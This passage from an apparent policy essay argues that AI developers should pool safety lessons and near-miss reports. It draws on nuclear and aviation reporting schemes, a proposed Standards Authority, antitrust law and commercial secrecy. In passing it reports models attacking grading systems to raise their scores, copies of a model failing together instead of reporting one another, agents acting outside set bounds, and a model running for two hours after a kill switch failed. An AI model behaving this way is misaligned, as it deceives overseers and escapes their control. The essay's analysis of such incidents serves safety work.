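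Other developers could apply at least three lessons from this to their own safety cases. Copies of a model can fail together, as Clymer warned, so a case should not rely on some agents to refuse or to report what others are doing. The grading system needs as much protection as the company's other systems, because a model may attack it to improve its score. A case also has to cover testing. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) points out that several of the year's incidents took place before the systems reached customers.

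Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic's search of its own test records, which turned up three break-ins, is the best evidence that one company's disclosure can change what another does. Developers can learn just as much from smaller failures. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Any developer whose safety case relies on a quick shutdown now has a reason to test its own kill switch.

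A discovery about what models can do may also undermine another company's safety case. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A rival that had argued its own model could not do original work in cryptography would have to test that claim again.

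No channel collects the far larger number of events that never become public. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents acted outside the bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many were presumably trivial, but together they are probably the best existing record of how safeguards fail in practice, and each company has only its own part of that record.

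### How nuclear operators and airlines learn from near misses

Two older industries, one of them nuclear power, set up channels for sharing safety lessons after one had failed to reach the people who needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake in March 1979 and part of the core melted.

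American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, then grade the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff can speak frankly, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators created a similar worldwide association.

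A regulator backed INPO's peer pressure on nuclear utilities. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and senior executives left. The utilities also had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, since one more accident could have turned the public against all of them, and most did not compete for customers at the time.

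Aviation is the closer comparison because airlines compete. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew misunderstood the same kind of instruction and crashed into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

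The benefit of pooling is easy to calculate. Suppose a hidden flaw causes a near miss about once a year at each of five AI developers. The chance that a particular developer sees one within three months is

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

while the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.71

If they share reports, all five can then fix the flaw.

Parts of the aviation model would carry over to AI. Individuals report directly to NASA, so an airline's lawyers do not decide which incidents the agency learns about. An AI version could take reports from engineers and evaluators as well as from companies. Anonymity would be weaker, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of an unusual failure might identify the company. The FAA can offer leniency only because it can punish. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, so a federal scheme could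 offer little leniency until lawmakers granted that power. California could start by promising not to use voluntary reports of near misses as evidence under SB 53.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might fill part of this gap. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays an account by The Information of the functions under discussion:

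- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- clarifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, and some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

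These functions do not include reviewing safety cases, but rules for carrying out existing commitments could specify what a safety case must contain before a company may call it adequate. Google DeepMind now decides this for itself. Rules on incident reports could turn scattered disclosures into a record that everyone can search, if the Authority shared the reports it received.

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to them later if their models reach a threshold that the Authority would set. The founders have not decided how membership will work.

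The companies based their plan on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that the new body's enforcement powers have not been set out. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that the supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports Karpf's argument.

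The three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but as of early December they do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive. The signatories of September's White House accord, which include Meta, have firmer deadlines. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So they will probably choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any.

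### Whether competition law stands in the way

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and companies have asked for protection from it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable.

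OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust exemption for its talks with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping each other on safety. Several antitrust officials agree. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited developers to bring him any concerns. He also pointed to a 2014 government statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little legal risk if they did not share information about prices, output, customers or plans.

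The dispute is mostly about coordinated slowdowns rather than shared lessons. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and existing protections for joint research cover it only in part. The 2014 statement does not settle whether such a slowdown would be legal.

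A developer can usually share lessons without disclosing competitively sensitive information if it leaves out its plans. For example, it could tell rivals that reviewers rejected its safeguards case because the red team had tested only half of the harmful requests. Adding that it would therefore hold the model back until March would give competitors a launch date.

Competition law is a poor excuse for keeping failed safety arguments secret, but a narrow exemption from it would still be useful. Officials who promise not to sue cannot stop a private company from suing, and cautious lawyers may advise against sharing anything without legal protection. Opponents of exemptions also object mainly to broad ones. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in September that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption seemed to want barriers against challengers.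 A bill limited to threat information would do little to help them keep competitors out.

### Secrecy and self-interest

Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Mowshowitz thinks it explains why companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, since even companies with no misconduct to hide want to protect their intellectual property. Lessons are easier to share without revealing secrets. For example, any developer could ask its own staff METR's question about misleading written reasoning without knowing anything about Anthropic's training methods.

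Some lessons lose their value without their sensitive details. A warning that "a safeguard failed" is useless to rivals if they do not learn which kind of safeguard failed or why. A neutral body could hold the full account of such lessons and send each developer only what it needs. For example, it could send the details of an unpatched jailbreak first to companies that have the same weakness.

Critics also say that the leading firms will write the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, argues that mandatory assessments and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he also says that Anthropic has lobbied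 for rules that apply from 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use, and would therefore cover start-ups that adapt smaller models.

Sacks is right that the threshold matters, because it once picked out only the strongest models and now covers many ordinary ones. But the EU's AI Act uses the same figure, so the number alone is weak evidence of a plot against competitors. Private standards are not suspicious in themselves. Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that private and professional bodies already set standards in advance for everything from building materials to electrical products. The Authority's founders would have a stronger case if they did not also decide who counts as a frontier developer. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that a regulator set the standards after hearing from industry, government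 analysts and independent researchers.

Rules can also lock in a method too early. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on well-established issues and leave the newest technical ones to specialised partners. A standard for safety cases could already cover how to document a red-team exercise. But how to argue that a model is not scheming is still a research question, and developers would learn more by sharing failed attempts than by agreeing on standard wording.

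One reason to keep the exchange of lessons separate from the writing of rules is that Cohere or a small developer of open models may reasonably refuse to follow standards that its largest rivals wrote. It would still benefit from learning that a kill switch had failed, and it may have fewer staff to find such a fault itself. If the Authority sent incident findings only to its members, the companies with the least experience of safety cases would have to learn the same lessons through their own accidents.
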